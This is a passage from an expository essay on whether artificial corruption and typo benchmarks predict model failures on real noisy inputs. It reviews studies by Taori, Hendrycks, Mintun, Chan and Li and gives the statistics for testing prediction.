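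Anyone who can choose the error weights after seeing the results can make either model win. The designer should therefore fix the weights beforehand or, if users' needs differ, publish the tipping point of 19 and let each user decide which side of it they are on.

The pharmacy may be able to use both models. It could estimate the damage in each input, perhaps from the share of words that aren't in a dictionary, then send the heavily damaged inputs to B and the rest to A. If the sorting were perfect, the total would fall to 6,152 mistakes, fewer than either model makes alone. But B would still misread 122 of the 1,000 prescriptions, so a pharmacist should read all 1,000 anyway.

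## Whether artificial noise predicts failure on real noise

Weighting severity levels by how often they occur predicts failure on real noise well only if artificial noise affects models in much the same way. Researchers can test this by giving many models both kinds of input. If the models that do best on artificial noise also make the fewest errors on real noise, the artificial scores are useful for choosing between models.

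### Why the test has to control for clean accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers on artificially altered photographs and on unaltered photographs that differ from those in ImageNet.

A plain correlation between the two scores would be misleading, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Among 78 standard models, accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later set collected to reproduce ImageNet's test photographs. Any test on which better classifiers score higher would therefore seem to predict ImageNetV2 accuracy, even if it were unrelated to robustness. A robustness benchmark is worth running only if it predicts something that clean accuracy doesn't.

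Taori and colleagues control for clean accuracy by fitting a line through the standard models' results. The line gives β(x), the accuracy on the new photographs that they would expect from a model with clean accuracy x. *Effective robustness* is how far a model lands above or below the line:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs. The line was fit on a log-odds scale, where an improvement from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%.

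In their example, one model's accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts 70% for the first model and 80% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +5 and −4 points. Someone who needs a classifier for the new photographs should still pick the second model, because it is more accurate on them. Effective robustness is for judging whether a training method or a benchmark adds anything beyond clean accuracy.

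### Unaltered photographs and video frames

Taori and colleagues then calculated each model's effective robustness on artificial corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C, and correlated it with effective robustness on the natural sets. They left the standard models out of this step. ObjectNet shows objects in various scenes, and the last two columns are for single video frames.

| Artificial corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
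|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The main text reports a correlation of 0.24 between the average and ImageNetV2, from a slightly different calculation. At a correlation of 0.25, the artificial scores account for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They account for about 36% on the ImageNet video frames.

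Taori and colleagues conclude that current artificial measures are at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. This is fair for the photographs they used, but ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet aren't collections of damaged pictures. A low correlation there shows that resistance to speckle and blur doesn't help much with unfamiliar photographs in general, but not whether artificial blur predicts errors on real blur. Video frames probably contain more motion blur and compression than photographs someone chose to upload, which might explain why the correlations were higher for video, but nobody tested this.

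The models also differ too little on ImageNetV2 to leave much to predict. Their effective robustness there ranges only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, and some of that range must be sampling error. Scores on artificial corruptions vary far more. ResNet-50 got 41.6% of the corrupted images right, and a version with extra training, DeepAugment and AugMix, got 58.3%. On ImageNetV2, the same training improved effective robustness by only 0.7 points, from −0.77 to −0.08.

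Individual correlations also depend on technical details. The brightness test's correlation with ObjectNet was 0.48 on the public ImageNet-C files, which are compressed JPEGs, but only 0.11 when the researchers' own program changed the brightness in memory.

A test can also predict real results without being a good target for training. Brightness was among the best predictors for ImageNetV2, but training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes raised its effective robustness only from −0.36 to −0.28. If developers train for such a test, their models' scores will rise without a matching gain on real photographs, and the test will stop predicting real results well.

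### Photographs with real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison between ten networks' errors on 1,000 real blurry photographs and their errors on ImageNet-C's four kinds of artificial blur. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry".

The table shows six of the networks. AugMix trains a network on photographs altered by random mixtures of simple edits. DeepAugment uses photographs distorted by another neural network, and adversarial training uses photographs with tiny changes chosen to fool the network being trained.

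| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean error | Artificial blur error | Real blur error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times as many labelled images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the artificial and real blur tests rank the networks similarly, but they don't report a correlation. Calculated from their published figures for all ten networks, the correlation is 0.87, and it rises to 0.97 after controlling for clean error. The paper lists the four separate blur results for one network, ResNet-152, on the wrong scale, but the average used here looks right. Artificial blur therefore predicted which networks would handle real blur best, and clean accuracy doesn't explain the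 relationship.

Results on artificial blur poorly predicted the size of the improvement on real blur, though. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error rate by 20 percentage points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur.

The evidence is also narrow. All ten networks are closely related. The photographs cover only blur and have no severity levels or human scores, so they can't show whether blur too heavy for people to see through helps predict anything.

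The other new tests in the paper had mixed results. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. But neither method helped much when networks trained on photographs of shops in North America were tested on shops in France, where the error was 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. On a set of clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, better performance on the standard test was enough to explain the gains.

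Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. This is too strong, given the results on pictures of French shops. Their findings are consistent with those of Taori and colleagues if a benchmark of artificial blur predicts performance on real blur but not on every kind of unfamiliar picture.

### When training resembles the test

ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its corruptions, but a network can train on something that looks very similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied how much this matters. An *augmentation* is a random edit to training images, such as a rotation or a colour change. One augmentation they discuss overlays several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks like motion blur. Networks trained on edits of this kind did much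 better on motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

They used a neural network's internal features to measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. Let f(t) be the average change in these features when an edit t alters a fixed set of images. The distance between a training method and a corruption is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

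where A is a large sample of the edits used in training and c is drawn from the corruption. The formula takes the closest edit rather than the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of speckle and motion blur, its errors on speckle stayed low until speckle had almost disappeared from the mixture.

Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of 15 corruption types, a smaller distance between the edits and the corruption was associated with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. They then created new corruptions as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, although some still beat ordinary training.

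The new corruptions were artificial too, so this experiment doesn't directly test real damage. But it is a good reason to distrust a high score from a model whose training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. It may also help explain why artificial blur overstated the gains on real blur. The problem remains, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to making networks robust to corruption.

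Belinkov and Bisk found the same problem in translation, where training on shuffled letters helped with shuffled letters but not with real misspellings.

These image studies used classifiers from 2021 or earlier. Newer models may have seen many blurry and noisy pictures in training, as Li and colleagues argued when they built LAION-C, so the correlations could now be higher or lower.

### Simulated typos inside language models

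*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of text damage in four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. None of the damage came from real users. The typos replaced letters with characters from neighbouring keys, and the synonyms came from a dictionary database.

They measured how much a model's continuation of the text changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different. They also measured the model's average surprise at each token, which was 3.92 on clean text. Lower values mean better predictions. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 model:

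| Damage | Change in output at 5% | Change in output at 30% | Surprise at 5% | Surprise at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |

Neighbouring-key typos had much the same effect as random characters and a very different effect from synonyms. This agrees with HIVE, where the choice of wrong key made only a small difference. But the percentages refer to characters in the top two rows and words in the bottom two. Changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, so the typos affected far more words than the synonyms did, and only comparisons within each pair of rows are fair.

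Random characters and neighbouring keys also had similar effects on GPT-2's internal representations, moving them furthest from those for clean text. Part of this shift is an artefact, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The method compares the two texts position by position, but a misspelled word often splits into more tokens, which changes the position of every later word.

The surprise measure also becomes unreliable under heavy damage. For random characters, it fell from 7.21 at 30% damage to 6.73 at 50%, even though the output changed more. A severity scale based on surprise alone would therefore rate the 50% text as easier than the 30% text. The drop may occur because heavily damaged text breaks into short tokens that are easier to guess.

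Chan and colleagues found that two kinds of simulated error have similar effects on small models. They didn't use real typing errors or measure whether answers were correct, so their results don't show whether either kind of simulated error predicts how often a model will fail for its users.

### How to test prediction with real typing errors

A homework website could run that test on its own messages. It would collect questions that contain mistakes and get a clean version of each by asking the writer what they meant to type. A program would then add artificial errors to each clean version, matching the number of edits between the clean version and the original. Every model would answer all three versions, and the analyst would check whether a model's accuracy loss on the artificial errors predicts its accuracy loss on the real ones, after controlling for clean accuracy.

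The test needs many models. If the correlation is 0.6, ten models give a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero. Thirty models narrow it to between 0.31 and 0.79. Different versions of one model tend to behave alike, so the thirty should come from as many developers as possible.

The program could also make several artificial versions of each question, for example with random letters, neighbouring keys or MulTypo's rules. People found MulTypo's typos more natural in most languages, but only comparing these versions would show whether MulTypo's typos also better predict failure on real noise.

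### Noise that fits the scene

A benchmark can look unrealistic because its noise doesn't belong in the picture, such as snow in a living room. Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to avoid this in *R2-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that find an object in a picture or video from a description, an example image or a sound.

The user describes a setting, such as an indoor virtual meeting. A language model then proposes suitable test images and types of noise, and a second copy of the model checks the proposal. It might reject fog because fog doesn't occur indoors. The program adds the noise in the order it would occur in reality. Misspellings come first, then weather or background sound, then camera or microphone faults, and finally compression.

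Li and colleagues compared the choices of noise with those of human annotators. Agreement was 65% without checking and 86% after two rounds of checking. The share of choices that people rated as reasonable also rose from 87% to 91%.

This shows that checking made the noise more plausible. Li and colleagues didn't compare the results with errors on naturally degraded inputs, so it is unknown whether the checked noise also better predicts failure on real noise. As with MulTypo's typos, noise can look realistic and still be far too strong or too common.

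The results suggest which types of noise can substitute for each other. Different kinds of blur tended to cause errors on the same examples, so one kind may be a reasonable substitute for another. Misspellings, missing letters and grammar mistakes lowered scores by similar amounts on average, but on different examples. A benchmark with only one of these could therefore estimate the average drop in score fairly well and still miss many of the failures that the others cause.

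### Whether light or heavy damage predicts better

Taori and colleagues averaged each corruption over its five severity levels, so their correlations don't show which levels are most useful. The level matters because rankings can change with severity. In one R2-Bench test, a system called LAVT came last of five under light noise and third under heavy noise, while X-Decoder did the reverse, although the gaps were small.

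Taori and colleagues' collection includes the results at each severity, so a first analysis needs no new data. An analyst could calculate effective robustness separately at each severity, fitting a new baseline each time, and correlate it with effective robustness on the natural sets. Running the same models on the real blurry photographs would make the comparison more relevant.

Light damage could look like a worse predictor than it is, because models differ so little at low severities that sampling error hides the differences. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. Random error lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

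$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{artificial}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{real}}}$$

Suppose the test on real noise has a reliability of 0.8:

| Artificial damage | True correlation with real noise | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Heavy | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

Heavy damage seems to predict real failure slightly better than light damage does, even though light damage is more strongly related to it. Adding test items at the light level would correct this by making those scores more reliable.

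The analyst should also check whether heavy-damage scores improve a forecast based on light damage. One method is to predict each model's errors on real noise from its clean and light-damage scores, then add the heavy-damage score and see whether the predictions improve. The analyst should test these predictions on models from developers whose models were not used to fit the predictor.

Finally, the analyst would divide the heavily damaged items into those most people can recognise and those they can't, using human scores like the ones Shen and colleagues collected, and add each group to the forecast separately. If the unreadable group improves predictions of failure on real inputs, it belongs in a benchmark meant for forecasting, even though users would never send such items. If it doesn't, the designer can leave it out of the forecast and report it as a separate test of decoding.
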